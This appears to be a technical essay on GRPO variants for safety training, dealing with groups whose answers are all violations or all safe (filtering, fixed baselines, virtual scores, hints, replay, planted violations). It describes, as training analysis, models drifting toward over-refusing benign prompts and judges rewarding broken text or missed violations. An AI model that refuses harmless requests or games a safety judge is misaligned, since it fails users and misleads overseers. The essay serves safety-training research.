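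*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) similarly modifies DAPO to amplify the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts that pass the filter. In safety training, this would more strongly reinforce a rare refusal of a request that the model usually fulfils. It would do the same for unsafe answers that the judge mistakenly marks as safe, which can outnumber the truly safe answers when those are rare.

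### Filtering before sampling

A developer can also filter the training set in advance by sampling answers to each prompt and removing prompts with a very high or very low pass rate. This avoids repeatedly sampling answers to those prompts during training. Liu and colleagues filtered the single-turn data in their tool-calling study this way, but they call a single round of filtering before training unreliable, because prompts move between producing uniform and mixed groups as the model changes.

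Sampling error adds to the problem. Suppose the developer samples eight answers per prompt and keeps only prompts with a mixed group. A prompt with a safe rate of 5% has a 34% chance of staying, so the filter permanently removes about two thirds of such prompts. With dynamic sampling, the same prompt has a 98% chance of producing at least one mixed group if it comes up ten times, even if its safe rate never improves.

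A low pass rate is the wrong reason to remove a harmful prompt, because the developer wants to find requests that the model always fulfils. Such prompts belong on a separate list, where they can be handled differently.

Liu and colleagues instead update the selection during training. If all of a prompt's answers were correct in the last one or two epochs, they skip it without generating new ones. This works for tool-calling because solved prompts usually stay solved. In safety training it would remove DAPO's protection against regressions, because the trainer cannot detect a new violation on a prompt it does not sample. Sampling a small random share of the skipped prompts in every epoch would restore some of that protection with little extra computation.

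### What to log

After filtering, the batch's average reward is a poor measure of the model's safety. In groups of eight, every kept group contains between one and seven safe answers, so the logged safe rate lies between 12.5% and 87.5%, even if the model answers safely 99.99% of the time.

Hecate0821 warns that the logged reward comes out too low because the filter discards high-reward answers, and proposes logging rewards both before and after the filter. In safety training, the logged reward can be too low or too high. For example, if 1,000 groups consist of 800 with no violations, 100 with only violations, and 100 mixed groups with half their answers safe, the true safe rate is 85%. If the 800 and the first 100 are swapped, it is 15%. The filtered log shows 50% in both cases.

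The all-violation and no-violation shares also need separate curves. If all-violation groups fall from 45% to 5% while no-violation groups rise from 5% to 45%, training is succeeding, but a single "uniform" curve can stay at 50% throughout. It can also stay at 50% if the opposite happens. The number of sampling rounds per step, which verl records, has the same weakness, because both kinds of uniform group increase it.

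Averages over all prompts can still hide a single type of attack that always succeeds, so it helps to log both shares for each category of prompt. Counting how often the trainer sampled and kept each prompt is enough to find the prompts that never reach an update.

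## Scoring answers against a fixed reference

Instead of discarding uniform groups, a developer can make them produce an update by comparing each answer with a constant that does not depend on the rest of the group. The simplest fixed-reference advantage is

A = 2r − 1

With a yes-or-no reward r, the formula 2r − 1 gives every safe answer +1 and every violation −1. When all eight sampled answers are safe, or all eight are violations, GRPO gives them zero instead. Nie and colleagues, who tested the formula against GRPO, point out that it amounts to a fixed baseline of 0.5, since 2r − 1 = 2 × (r − 0.5).

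A fixed reference also removes the distortion in groups whose scores are nearly equal. The eight violations scored 0.010 to 0.017 now get advantages between −0.98 and −0.97, so the least bad of them no longer gets +1.53.

### What all-violation groups contribute on average

Nie and colleagues prove that when every answer in a group is a violation, lowering the probability of all of them helps on average. The probability that an answer is a violation is q = 1 − p.

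- A group contains only violations with probability q^G.
- The average direction that makes a sampled violation more likely is ∇q / q. Because p and q add up to 1, this equals −∇p / q.
- The advantage of −1 flips the sign, giving +∇p / q.
- Multiplying by q^G gives the average contribution of all-violation groups, q^(G−1) × ∇p.

The chance that at least one of G answers is safe is 1 − q^G, and its gradient is G × q^(G−1) × ∇p. The average update from all-violation groups differs from this gradient only by the factor G, so it makes at least one safe answer more likely. But that chance rises only when p does, and GRPO's mixed groups already push in the direction of ∇p.

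For any constant b, the advantage r − b gives an expected update of ∇p over all groups, so a non-zero update does not mean more safety signal on average. The choice of b only determines which groups the update comes from. The table shows this for p = 0.01 and groups of eight. The last column gives the variance of the update relative to the ideal baseline, assuming that safe answers and violations have gradients of about the same size.

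| Baseline b | Safe answer | Violation | Share of the expected update from all-violation groups | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.01 (the true p) | +0.99 | −0.01 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 0.5 (half of 2r − 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 47% | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 93% | 100 |

Raising the fixed reference b from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the all-violation groups' share of the total from almost nothing to nearly half. The mixed groups' contribution falls by the same amount, so the total doesn't change, but the noise grows 25-fold. With GRPO's group mean as the reference, and no division by the standard deviation, the noise is about 1.1 on this scale.

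As before, this equivalence requires independent answers and holds only for the first update after sampling. It also requires an objective that does not divide each answer's contribution by its length. The original GRPO does divide by length, so a constant advantage systematically changes how long the answers are. If every answer gets −1, short answers are penalized more per token than long ones, and the model drifts toward longer violations. If every answer gets +1, it drifts toward shorter answers.

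### The GSM8K experiment

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with each advantage. They also tested models trained this way on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The table gives mean accuracy, with the number of seeds in brackets.

| Test | A = 2r − 1 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, G = 4 | 73.8% (7) | 28.4% (7) |
| GSM8K, G = 8 | 85.8% (5) | 81.7% (7) |
| MATH-500, G = 4 | 36.8% (1) | 31.8% (1) |
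| MATH-500, G = 8 | 29.3% (3) | 32.3% (3) |

Nie and colleagues call their baseline DrGRPO, but it divides by the group's standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO does not. Their table is therefore a comparison with standard GRPO, and they never tested the advantage with mean-centring alone. The mislabelling probably matters little for this result, because with yes-or-no rewards and four answers per group, the division changes the relative weight of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.2.

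The gain at G = 4 is large and holds for every seed. The worst run with 2r − 1 reached 64.6%, while the best baseline run reached 30.6%. But the untrained model scored 25.5% on the main test and 81% on 200 questions with longer answers, which suggests that its low score came partly from the test conditions. On those 200 questions, the baseline got 85.3% right on the first try and the fixed reference got 93.2%, with one trained model per method. The gap is 8 points there and 45 on the main test, so much of the difference on the main test may come from learning to answer within the test's limits.

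At G = 8 the baseline nearly catches up. Nie and colleagues attribute this to larger groups being uniform less often. But the G = 8 runs also accumulated gradients over eight batches instead of four. If each batch held one group, each step used 64 answers instead of 16, and the extra data may account for part of the improvement.

Results with the fixed reference also varied more across seeds, as one would expect from noisier updates. The standard deviation was 8.6 points at G = 4 and 4.0 at G = 8, against 1.2 and 0.4 for the baseline. On MATH-500 with G = 8, the three fixed-reference runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while the three baseline runs scored between 32.0% and 32.8%. Nie and colleagues do not count the MATH-500 results as support for their method.

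### Why a short run might still benefit

Two methods with the same expected update can behave differently over a few hundred steps. On a prompt with a low safe rate, GRPO may never make an update during a short run, while scoring against a fixed reference gives an update every time the prompt is sampled.

The training logs of Nie and colleagues fit this. In one run with 2r − 1, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10% within 200 steps, while about 70% of the baseline's groups were still uniform. They also tried an advantage that gives answers in uniform groups only ±1/G. They calculate that its expected update at p = 0.25 is 1.016 × ∇p, smaller than the baseline's 1.425 × ∇p, but it reached 45.9% and the baseline reached 28.4%. They conclude that getting some signal from every group matters more than the expected size of the update.

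The reply is weakest when the model almost never succeeds, which is also when safety training would need it most. Nie and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, which began and ended at 17.4%. They argue that all-wrong groups give a useful update only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the formula, q^(G−1) is close to 1 when p is tiny, but ∇p is close to zero. A model that practically always fulfils a harmful request is in the same position.

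### Where the suppressed probability goes

When all eight answers in a group are violations, lowering their probability must raise the probability of other answers, but the group gives no information about which ones those should be.

A small model shows the mechanics. Suppose the model gives four kinds of answer to a weapons request, and each kind has its own parameter, called a logit, with the probabilities proportional to e^logit. When all eight answers get −1, each logit changes by the learning rate times

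(probability of this kind) − (its share of the eight answers)

The next table applies this to a group with six plain sets of instructions and two sets hidden in a story.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Sampled | Effect of one small update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 65% | 6 | loses probability |
| Instructions inside a story | 33% | 2 | receives about 98% of what plain instructions lose |
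| Refusal | 1% | 0 | receives about 1% |
| Broken text | 1% | 0 | receives about 1% |

Almost all the probability moves from one violation to another. In a group with five plain answers and three stories, it moves in the opposite direction. Over many all-violation groups these movements cancel, leaving a small, steady gain for the unsampled kinds of answer, as the theorem requires. Refusals and broken text gain equally. The safety judge would probably pass broken text, since it contains no usable instructions, so it counts toward p. The theorem guarantees more answers that the judge accepts, but these need not be good refusals.

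In a mixed group with one refusal and seven violations, the mean-centred advantage raises the logit for refusals by 0.109 times the learning rate and leaves the logit for broken text unchanged. The all-violation group raised both logits by 0.01 times the learning rate. Sampling one refusal therefore makes the push toward refusals about eleven times as strong and removes the push toward broken text.

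In a real network the answers share parameters, so the redistribution is harder to predict. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that only lowering the probability of bad outputs gives the model no target and has no natural stopping point, because a log-probability can fall without limit. They also cite Ren and Sutherland's analysis, in which a single negative update moves probability toward alternatives the model already favours. On a prompt where the model almost always complies, those alternatives are mostly other ways of complying.

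Wang and colleagues took answers from the final model and measured, at earlier points in training, whether the negative part of the update made those answers more likely. It did when they trained models only to forget certain facts. When they trained Gemma4-E4B with GRPO to call software tools, the positive part made the final answers more likely, while the negative part mostly made them less likely. They interpret this as a sign that negative updates keep the model exploring, but add that the measurement cannot show whether exploration finds better answers.

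Fixed penalties can also make training collapse. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines PSR-NSR, which gives every correct answer +0.1 and every wrong answer −1. The paper shows one stable run and one that collapsed, in which the number of fully solved problems fell sharply and wrong answers surged. Training in its experiments was less stable when the penalty was larger relative to the reward. It also cites REINFORCE experiments by Xiong and colleagues, in which keeping all-wrong groups without normalizing the advantages badly hurt performance. Filtering out those groups or normalizing the advantages brought performance close to GRPO's.

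Under the conditions above, these collapses can't come from a wrong average direction. An advantage of +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one equals 1.1r − 1, or about 1.1(r − 0.91), where r is the reward, so the expected update is 1.1 × ∇p. The likely causes are noise and repeated pushes away from wrong answers when there are no correct answers to push toward. But negative updates can also help. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the work by Zhu and colleagues that introduced PSR-NSR, a reward of −1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones beat the baselines when the test allowed many attempts per problem.

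### Adding virtual scores to the group

NGRPO keeps GRPO's standardization but adds an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward, r_max, to the group's statistics:

A_i = (r_i − mean′) / (std′ + eps)

Here mean′ and std′ are the mean and standard deviation of the set containing the G real rewards and r_max. The imaginary answer has no text, so the model never trains on it. With eight violations and r_max = 1, mean′ is 1/9 and std′ is 0.314, so every violation gets an advantage of −0.35. With eight safe answers, all nine rewards are equal and every advantage stays at zero.

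The virtual score also changes the advantages in mixed groups. With one safe answer in eight, the safe answer's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87 and each violation's goes from −0.38 to −0.53. At p = 0.01, the expected update is about 15% smaller than GRPO's, because the weaker push on rare safe answers outweighs the gain from all-violation groups. In near-uniform groups, the virtual score helps by keeping the division by the standard deviation from inflating small differences. The eight violations scored 0.010 to 0.017 all get advantages between −0.34 and −0.36.

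Every group's advantages now add up to less than zero, except when all the answers are correct, so Nan and colleagues clip negative updates more tightly (0.16) than positive ones (0.24). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and combined the chances of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts, for k from 1 to 256, into a single score. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored 28.33, DAPO 30.27 and NGRPO 31.28. On AMC23, another competition set, GRPO scored 81.04, DAPO 83.40 and NGRPO 86.09.

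A version of NGRPO that did not learn from all-wrong groups, but kept the other two changes, scored 30.54 on AIME and 84.37 on AMC. Learning from all-wrong groups therefore accounts for about a quarter of NGRPO's improvement over GRPO on AIME and a third on AMC. Adding four virtual scores instead of one roughly doubles the penalty on all-wrong groups, and it cut the AIME score to 28.85, barely above GRPO's. The tables don't show how much the scores vary across seeds, and AIME has only 30 problems.

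AVSPO, by He and colleagues, adds virtual scores only to uniform groups, and only when the share of such groups in the batch exceeds a threshold that adjusts during training. It adds more of them when uniform groups are common:

K = G × √(share of uniform groups), rounded up, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of G

In an all-wrong group, the K virtual rewards are evenly spaced from 0.1 down to 0.1/K. In an all-correct group, they run from K/(K + 1) down to 1/(K + 1). If half the groups are uniform and G = 8, K is 6, and the standardized advantage is −0.73 for every wrong answer and +0.73 for every correct one. The value 0.1 has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. AVSPO is therefore ordinary GRPO on mixed groups, while in a uniform group it gives every answer the same advantage, negative if the answers are wrong and positive if they are correct. For groups of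 eight, the size of that advantage is between 0.35 and 0.81. AVSPO doesn't add virtual rewards to near-uniform groups, so their inflated differences remain.

He et al. trained six Qwen2.5 models and report average gains of roughly 4 to 6 points over GRPO on seven benchmarks. They also examined the two kinds of uniform group separately, using a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and five seeds.

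| Method | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.6% |
| Virtual scores in all-correct groups only | 60.8% |
| Virtual scores in all-wrong groups only | 63.2% |
| Virtual scores in both | 67.2% |

In a separate comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, AVSPO scored 74.1% on MATH, compared with 67.1% for dropping uniform groups and 68.3% for DAPO, which had to generate 1.8 times as many answers.

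The GSM8K results make these gains look less secure. GRPO lowered accuracy for all six models, in one case from 80.2% to 49.8%. AVSPO scored higher than GRPO, but in five of the six cases it still scored below the model before training, so part of its advantage is that it lowered accuracy less.

He and colleagues also report that AVSPO cut the share of uniform groups by 58–63%. When only all-correct groups got virtual scores, their share fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, even though the model became more accurate and should have produced more of them. He and colleagues probably counted groups after adding the virtual scores, which by construction make the rewards differ.

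### Weighting by uncertainty

RL-ZVP gives different tokens in a uniform group different advantages. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, base these on entropy, H_t, which measures how uncertain the model was when it chose token t:

- in an all-correct group, A_t = α × H_t
- in an all-wrong group, A_t = −α × (H_max − H_t)

Each token in a wrong answer gets −α(H_max − H), where H is the token's entropy, H_max is the highest entropy of any token in the same answer, and α is a constant. If three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, they get −1.9α, −1.5α and 0. The penalty is therefore largest where the model had few likely alternatives and smallest where it had many. Groups with both right and wrong answers keep their GRPO advantages.

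This has some appeal for an all-violation group. A model that always complies likely assigns very high probability to opening words such as "Sure, here is", so they would get nearly the full penalty. In a no-violation group, the opening words of a refusal would get almost no reinforcement if they were equally probable. But neither effect depends on what the words mean, and Le and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

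Across six benchmarks, RL-ZVP averaged 2.84 points higher accuracy than GRPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.15 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. On most of the benchmarks, it also beat methods that filter out uniform groups, even when those methods generated three to five times as many answers.

Later tests were less favourable. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline for two small Qwen3.5 models, and the six scores it lists rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. That pipeline also replayed earlier prompts, which may have left less to gain. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained on uniform groups alone and compared RL-ZVP with a method that estimates which tokens contribute to a correct answer. That method scored 3.2 points higher on average. The paper objects that entropy measures uncertainty, which can't distinguish useful reasoning from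 confused reasoning.

Feng and colleagues weight whole answers instead of tokens. Their method, LENS, lowers each wrong answer's reward by a penalty that grows with the probability the model gave that answer. Wrong answers in the same group then have different rewards, which GRPO standardizes as usual. On the MATH benchmark, LENS beat GRPO with two models, mainly on the harder problems. But in the pipeline of *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, LENS too scored close to GRPO.

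LENS has a serious drawback for safety because the standardized advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all eight answers are violations, the most probable ones get negative advantages and the least probable ones get positive advantages, so training reinforces unusual violations. If the penalties are evenly spaced, the least probable violation gets +1.53, however small the gaps between penalties are.

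### No-violation groups and benign prompts

Giving every safe answer a constant +1 can also make the refusal rate on benign prompts drift at random. Refusals and helpful answers to a benign prompt are both safe, so both get +1. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question about kitchen knives 30% of the time. A group of eight answers with four refusals makes refusals more likely, because half is more than 30%, and a group with one refusal makes them less likely. These updates cancel on average, since the probability p of a safe answer is 1 whatever the refusal rate, and ∇p is therefore zero. But the updates shrink as the refusal rate approaches 0% or 100%, so a long run can leave the model stuck almost never or almost always refusing, purely by chance.

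If the objective divides by answer length, the updates from different answers no longer cancel. Each token of a 50-token refusal gets ten times the upward push of a token in a 500-token helpful answer. The model then drifts toward refusing, even though the judge never scored refusals higher. GRPO avoids this because its advantage is zero when every answer in the group gets the same score.

On harmful prompts, a score of +1 may help preserve refusals that training on other tasks is eroding. It also strengthens whatever else the judge passes, including broken text and violations the judge misses.

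A developer can get an update from all-violation groups without these side effects. NGRPO leaves no-violation groups at zero, and a fixed −1 could also be limited to all-violation groups on harmful prompts, while every other group keeps its mean-centred advantage. The average update on each prompt would still point along ∇p, with extra weight on prompts where the model nearly always complies. This hybrid would not control which answers gain the probability that violations lose.

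## Changing which answers are in the group

When a group of violations also contains a refusal, the update moves probability from the violations to that refusal. A developer can get a mixed group by sampling more answers, or by adding a safe answer when all the sampled ones are violations and a violation when none is.

### How large a group would have to be

Bay and Yearick, who measured how far the average update from a small group falls short of the large-group update, also derive a rule for choosing the group size:

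G = 1 / (8 × ε × p(1 − p))

Here ε is the shortfall the developer will tolerate, so ε = 0.05 asks for 95% of the large-group update. (It has nothing to do with the small constant eps in the advantage formula.)

The update from one group is √(m(1 − m)) × D, where m is the fraction of safe answers in the group and D is the contrast between its safe answers and its violations. Across groups, m varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/G. Because √(m(1 − m)) is concave, this variation lowers its average. To second order, the relative reduction is 1/(8Gp(1 − p)), and setting that equal to ε gives the rule.

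The expansion works badly near 0 and 1, where many groups are uniform, so Bay and Yearick also calculate the exact sizes. The table gives these, with the rule's value in brackets.

| Safe rate p | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

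Extending the exact calculation for 95% gives a group size of about 340 answers at p = 0.01 and 3,300 at p = 0.001. In both cases the group must contain between three and four answers of the rare kind on average. The required group size therefore grows as safety training makes violations rarer. For a model that violates the rule once in 10,000 answers, a group would need more than 33,000 answers to one prompt, and a judge would have to grade them all.

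Moderately larger groups take a manageable amount of extra compute and may help. GSM8K runs did better with groups of eight than with groups of four, though part of that gain may come from the extra data per step.

The rule applies only to the standardized advantage. With the mean-centred advantage, the average update is (G − 1)/G of the full gradient whatever p is, so 20 answers give 95% on every prompt. Suppose one of 64 answers is safe. A single group of 64 gives an update of 0.124 × D with division by the standard deviation and 0.015 × D without it. Eight groups of eight, averaged together, give 0.041 × D and 0.014 × D. So without the division, one large group gives only a slightly larger update than several small groups from the same prompt.

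Larger groups also amplify judge errors. If every answer is a violation and the judge wrongly passes one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 in a group of eight and +7.94 in a group of 64.

### Hints when every answer fails

A hint in the prompt can help the model produce the missing good answer with much less computation. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of hint for mathematics problems. The first names the relevant concept or formula, the second outlines a strategy, and the third gives a concrete calculation step. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the hints from the known solutions.

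For the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints, since many early failures come from causes such as an unfamiliar answer format and disappear on their own. After that, if every answer in a group is wrong, the trainer tries hints from the most abstract to the most concrete until the model solves the problem. That solution replaces one randomly chosen wrong answer, and the trainer computes the standardized advantages as usual.

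With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven tests was 45.2% for GRPO and 50.9% with hints, using each run's best checkpoint. Only 17.4% of the samples needed hints. About three quarters of the gain comes from three small competition tests, where the model trained with hints solved ten more problems out of 100. The order of the hints also seems to matter. Going straight to the most concrete level gave 48.4%, and offering hints from the first step lowered the score by 9% in relative terms.

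A safety hint would be easier to write. If a request asks for weapons instructions disguised as a story, the developer could add a sentence that says what is being requested and tells the model to decline. Many models that comply with the disguised request would probably refuse it with the hint, so a few extra samples would add a refusal to the group.

### The answer came from a different prompt

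GRPO's gradient formula assumes that the sampled answers come from the behaviour being trained. Users will send the prompt without the hint, but the hinted answer is sampled from the model's behaviour on the prompt with the hint. There are three ways to handle this mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues train on the hinted prompt, computing the probability of the hinted answer with the hint in place. The formula remains valid, but for a different task, since the update makes the solution more likely when the hint is present. In a group of eight, the refusal's +2.65 applies to the hinted prompt. The only direct effect on the original prompt is −0.38 for each of the seven violations, about the same as the penalty from NGRPO's virtual score. Any further gain on the original prompt has to carry over from the hinted one.

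Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, give a toy example where what a model learns with a hint doesn't help without it. The model chooses between a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust method that works equally often with or without it. Training on the hinted prompt always favours the shortcut, although it is useless in deployment. In safety training, the equivalent shortcut is to refuse whenever the prompt states that a request is harmful.

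The trainer can **pretend the hint was not there** and treat the hinted answer as an ordinary sample for the original prompt. This raises the probability of refusing on that prompt in every group, instead of in one group out of 125 (at p = 0.001 and G = 8). But the update no longer estimates the gradient of p, and is closer to imitating a chosen answer. It can also be unstable, because raising the probability of very unlikely words produces large gradients. When Agrawal and colleagues trained this way, the gradients spiked and the reward collapsed.

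Agrawal and colleagues correct for sampling with a hint by multiplying each answer's weight by its probability without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. If p is the success rate without the hint and q is the success rate with it, they prove that the average multiplier is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, a success's credit falls on average to 0.2% of its usual value, and a failure's penalty roughly doubles.

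They present this as sensible credit assignment, and it is. But it also removes most of what the hint was meant to add. Take the advantage r − q, which they use in their analysis, and let s₊ and s₋ again be the average directions that make safe answers and violations more likely:

- Successes are a fraction q of the hinted answers. Together they contribute q × (p/q) × (1 − q) × s₊ = (1 − q) × p × s₊, which equals (1 − q) × ∇p.
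- Failures are a fraction 1 − q. Together they contribute −q × (1 − p) × s₋, which equals q × ∇p.
- The sum is ∇p.

The expected update is therefore the same as without a hint, and ∇p is tiny when the model almost always complies. With an exact correction, hinting has the same average effect as using a fixed reference of q.

In practice they apply the correction to each token separately, which is no longer exact but much less noisy. They show that the variance of each token's multiplier depends on the length of the hint and not on the length of the answer, and recommend the shortest hint that works. Tokens that the model would have written anyway keep nearly full credit, so a long mathematical solution can still teach a good deal. A refusal is less suited to this. If the hint raises the probability of its opening word from 0.001 to 0.99, that word keeps about 0.1% of its credit, while the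 rest of the sentence, which follows almost automatically, keeps all of it. The correction would thus cancel the push on the one word that decides whether the model refuses. (This follows from the formula, and nobody in these studies trained refusals.)

Their experiment used problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. There were 595 of these for the 7B model. The hints were the opening parts of reference solutions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on three unseen mathematics tests and on the hard training problems themselves. POPE, which Agrawal and colleagues reimplemented, is an earlier method that trains on the hinted prompt.

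| Method | 7B, tests | 7B, training problems | 3B, tests | 3B, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 1.0% |
| Hints, no correction (POPE) | 30.3% | 6.8% | 24.0% | 6.1% |
| Hints with correction | 31.7% | 6.2% | 25.2% | 1.3% |

The corrected method did best on the unseen tests at both model sizes, though the 3B results come from a single seed. On the problems the hints were for, it did no better than POPE, and with the 3B model it barely beat GRPO. In mathematics, the test scores matter more than the results on those problems. In safety training, the hard prompts are often the ones the developer wants to fix, so a method that improves the model in general but barely changes its answers to those prompts would be disappointing.

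The two teams also disagree about stability. Zhang and colleagues report that a ratio of this form, with the unhinted term in the numerator and the hinted term in the denominator, destabilized their training, whereas Agrawal and colleagues found that omitting the ratio caused the collapse. Their set-ups differ in at least one relevant way. Zhang and colleagues insert one hinted answer into a group of unhinted ones, while Agrawal and colleagues sample the whole group with the hint.

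### Restarting from a partial answer, and replay

Hu and colleagues' method, ExTra, needs no outside hints. When every answer in a group is wrong, it splits the answers into steps and finds the partial answer the model wrote with the least uncertainty, measured by average token entropy. In a later batch, the model continues from that partial answer, and only the new tokens contribute to the update. The mismatch is milder than with a hint because the model can reach this partial answer without help.

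With a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters, restarting alone raised average accuracy over GRPO by only 0.9 points and lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Most of the full method's gain of 4.9 points came from a second component, a bonus for correct answers that differ from earlier correct answers to the same problem. ExTra generated answers for 136,000 prompts over the run, slightly more than GRPO's 128,000 and far fewer than DAPO's 392,000.

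When every answer in the group is a violation, low uncertainty is a poor criterion for choosing which partial answer to continue from. Hu and colleagues found a modest correlation between uncertainty and success (−0.229) across 600 partial solutions. If a model always complies, its most confident partial answer is probably a fluent start to the forbidden instructions. A refusal sampled from that point would teach the model to stop halfway, which is useful, but not to refuse at the start.

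Replay stores successful answers from earlier in training and puts them into later groups. Agrawal and colleagues describe one such method, ExGRPO, which keeps a buffer of partly correct answers and mixes them with new ones. A refusal that turns up once in 1,000 answers could then appear in many groups. Replay can't help on a prompt where the model has never refused.

Stored answers come from an older version of the model, which creates another mismatch. *OP-GRPO* (2026) studies this mismatch in flow-matching models, a class of generative model. Correcting for it by putting the older model's probability into the ratio that GRPO clips led to clipping on more than 40% of the old samples. Keeping the usual ratio and applying a separate correction to the whole sequence reduced this to 11.8%. Such a correction accounts for changes in the model but not for how the stored answers were selected.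 A buffer that holds only refusals still makes refusals look more common than they are, though a developer may want that for a harmful prompt.

### Wrong answers on purpose

When no sampled answer is a violation, the group lacks a bad answer. The same happens in mathematics when the model always solves a problem. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters only on such problems. They used about 4,300 problems from MATH that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight, and trained for two epochs with groups of eight answers.

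They tried to restore the contrast at four points in the training process:

- **The prompt.** They added irrelevant information to the problem, or rephrased it.
- **The sampling.** They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, which makes answers more varied, or had the model write two of the eight answers wrong on purpose.
- **The reward.** They added half of a second score, from a reward model or from a judge that rated either the reasoning or how much an answer differed from the others.
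- **The advantage.** They added k imaginary answers with reward 0 when calculating the mean and standard deviation, which they call zero-padding.

The wrong answers came from appending an instruction to solve the problem like a student with one subtle, plausible misconception, and not to mention the misconception. The table gives average scores over eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

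| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Higher temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Judge of reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Judge of diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Zero-padding, k = 2 | 29.15 | 32.90 |
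| Zero-padding, k = 3 | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Plain GRPO still improved the larger model by three points, so the training set can't have produced only uniform groups. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing a test that requires eight correct answers out of eight, and such problems later produce mixed groups.

Including deliberately wrong answers in the group gave the best average for both models. For the smaller model, the gain persisted over three seeds, and the average score was 32.04 compared with 29.38 for GRPO. The 4B result is less certain because the table shows only one run, and nearly half of the gain comes from one science test, GPQA, where GRPO had left the model below its untrained score. On Llama-3.1-8B the gain was only 0.66 points. The method also raised scores by 1.8 to 3.1 points when the training set mixed solved problems with harder ones.

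Results depend heavily on how the developer makes the wrong answers. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution scored 27.70 and 33.38, worse than GRPO for both models. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so this method penalizes the correct reasoning along with the wrong final answer. Giving the model the start of a solution and steering it toward a chosen wrong answer scored higher, at 30.29 and 37.31, but still below GRPO on the 4B model.

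Zero-padding gives every correct answer the same positive advantage:

A = √(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)))

For eight answers this is 0.47 with k = 2 and 0.58 with k = 3. Like other fixed references, it gives the model no bad answer to move away from. It helped the smaller model but hurt the larger 4B model, which scored below GRPO at every setting of k tested (1, 2, 3, 8 and random). With k = 2, k = 8 and random k, the 4B model also scored below the untrained model.

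### Planting violations

A nearly safe model has the same problem as these mathematics models, and the arithmetic for planting violations looks attractive. Suppose the small model from the previous section, in which all violations share one logit, violates the rule once in 10,000 answers. About one in 1,250 groups of eight answers contains a violation, so training with standardized advantages lowers the violation logit by about 0.00026 times the learning rate per group on average. With two planted violations in every group, each violation gets a standardized advantage of −1.73, and the logit falls by 0.433 times the learning rate per group, about 1,600 times as much. This decrease stays the same as violations become rarer, whereas with ordinary sampling it shrinks.

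The main doubt about the method is whether it works on a real network, which can produce many kinds of violation. Yang and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, and list open-ended tasks as an open question. If the model writes its planted violations in one recognizable style, training may make that style less likely while barely reducing the violations that real attackers obtain. The failure of answer replacement in mathematics suggests that a refusal with a harmful paragraph added to the end would be an especially bad example, because the update would penalize the refusal too.

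Getting violations is also harder than getting wrong sums. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests should also refuse an instruction to answer one badly. The developer would need an attack that works, an earlier and less safe version of the model, or stored violations from early in training. If a plain instruction makes the model comply, the developer has found an attack and should train on that prompt directly. Keeping the instruction in the prompt during the update is a drawback for hints, but it helps here because the model learns not to follow the instruction.

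The examples can be dangerous. Including two violations per group for 4,300 prompts over two epochs takes 17,200 texts. In mathematics these are harmless mistakes, but for weapons requests they may include working instructions, which the developer has to generate, grade and store securely. Deliberately flawed instructions would be safer to keep, but the judge might not count them as violations, and they would teach the model less about dangerous answers.

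The same idea is easier to apply to benign prompts. If all eight answers to a harmless question about kitchen knives are helpful, the developer can tell the model to refuse in two of them and use a reward that counts needless refusals as failures. The planted refusals harm nobody, and their contrast with the helpful answers discourages over-refusal.

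## What safety-training experiments have found

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on mathematics, but Chen and colleagues studied GRPO on safety. In a pilot, they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with plain GRPO, a yes-or-no safety reward and eight answers per group. Half of the groups contained only violations.

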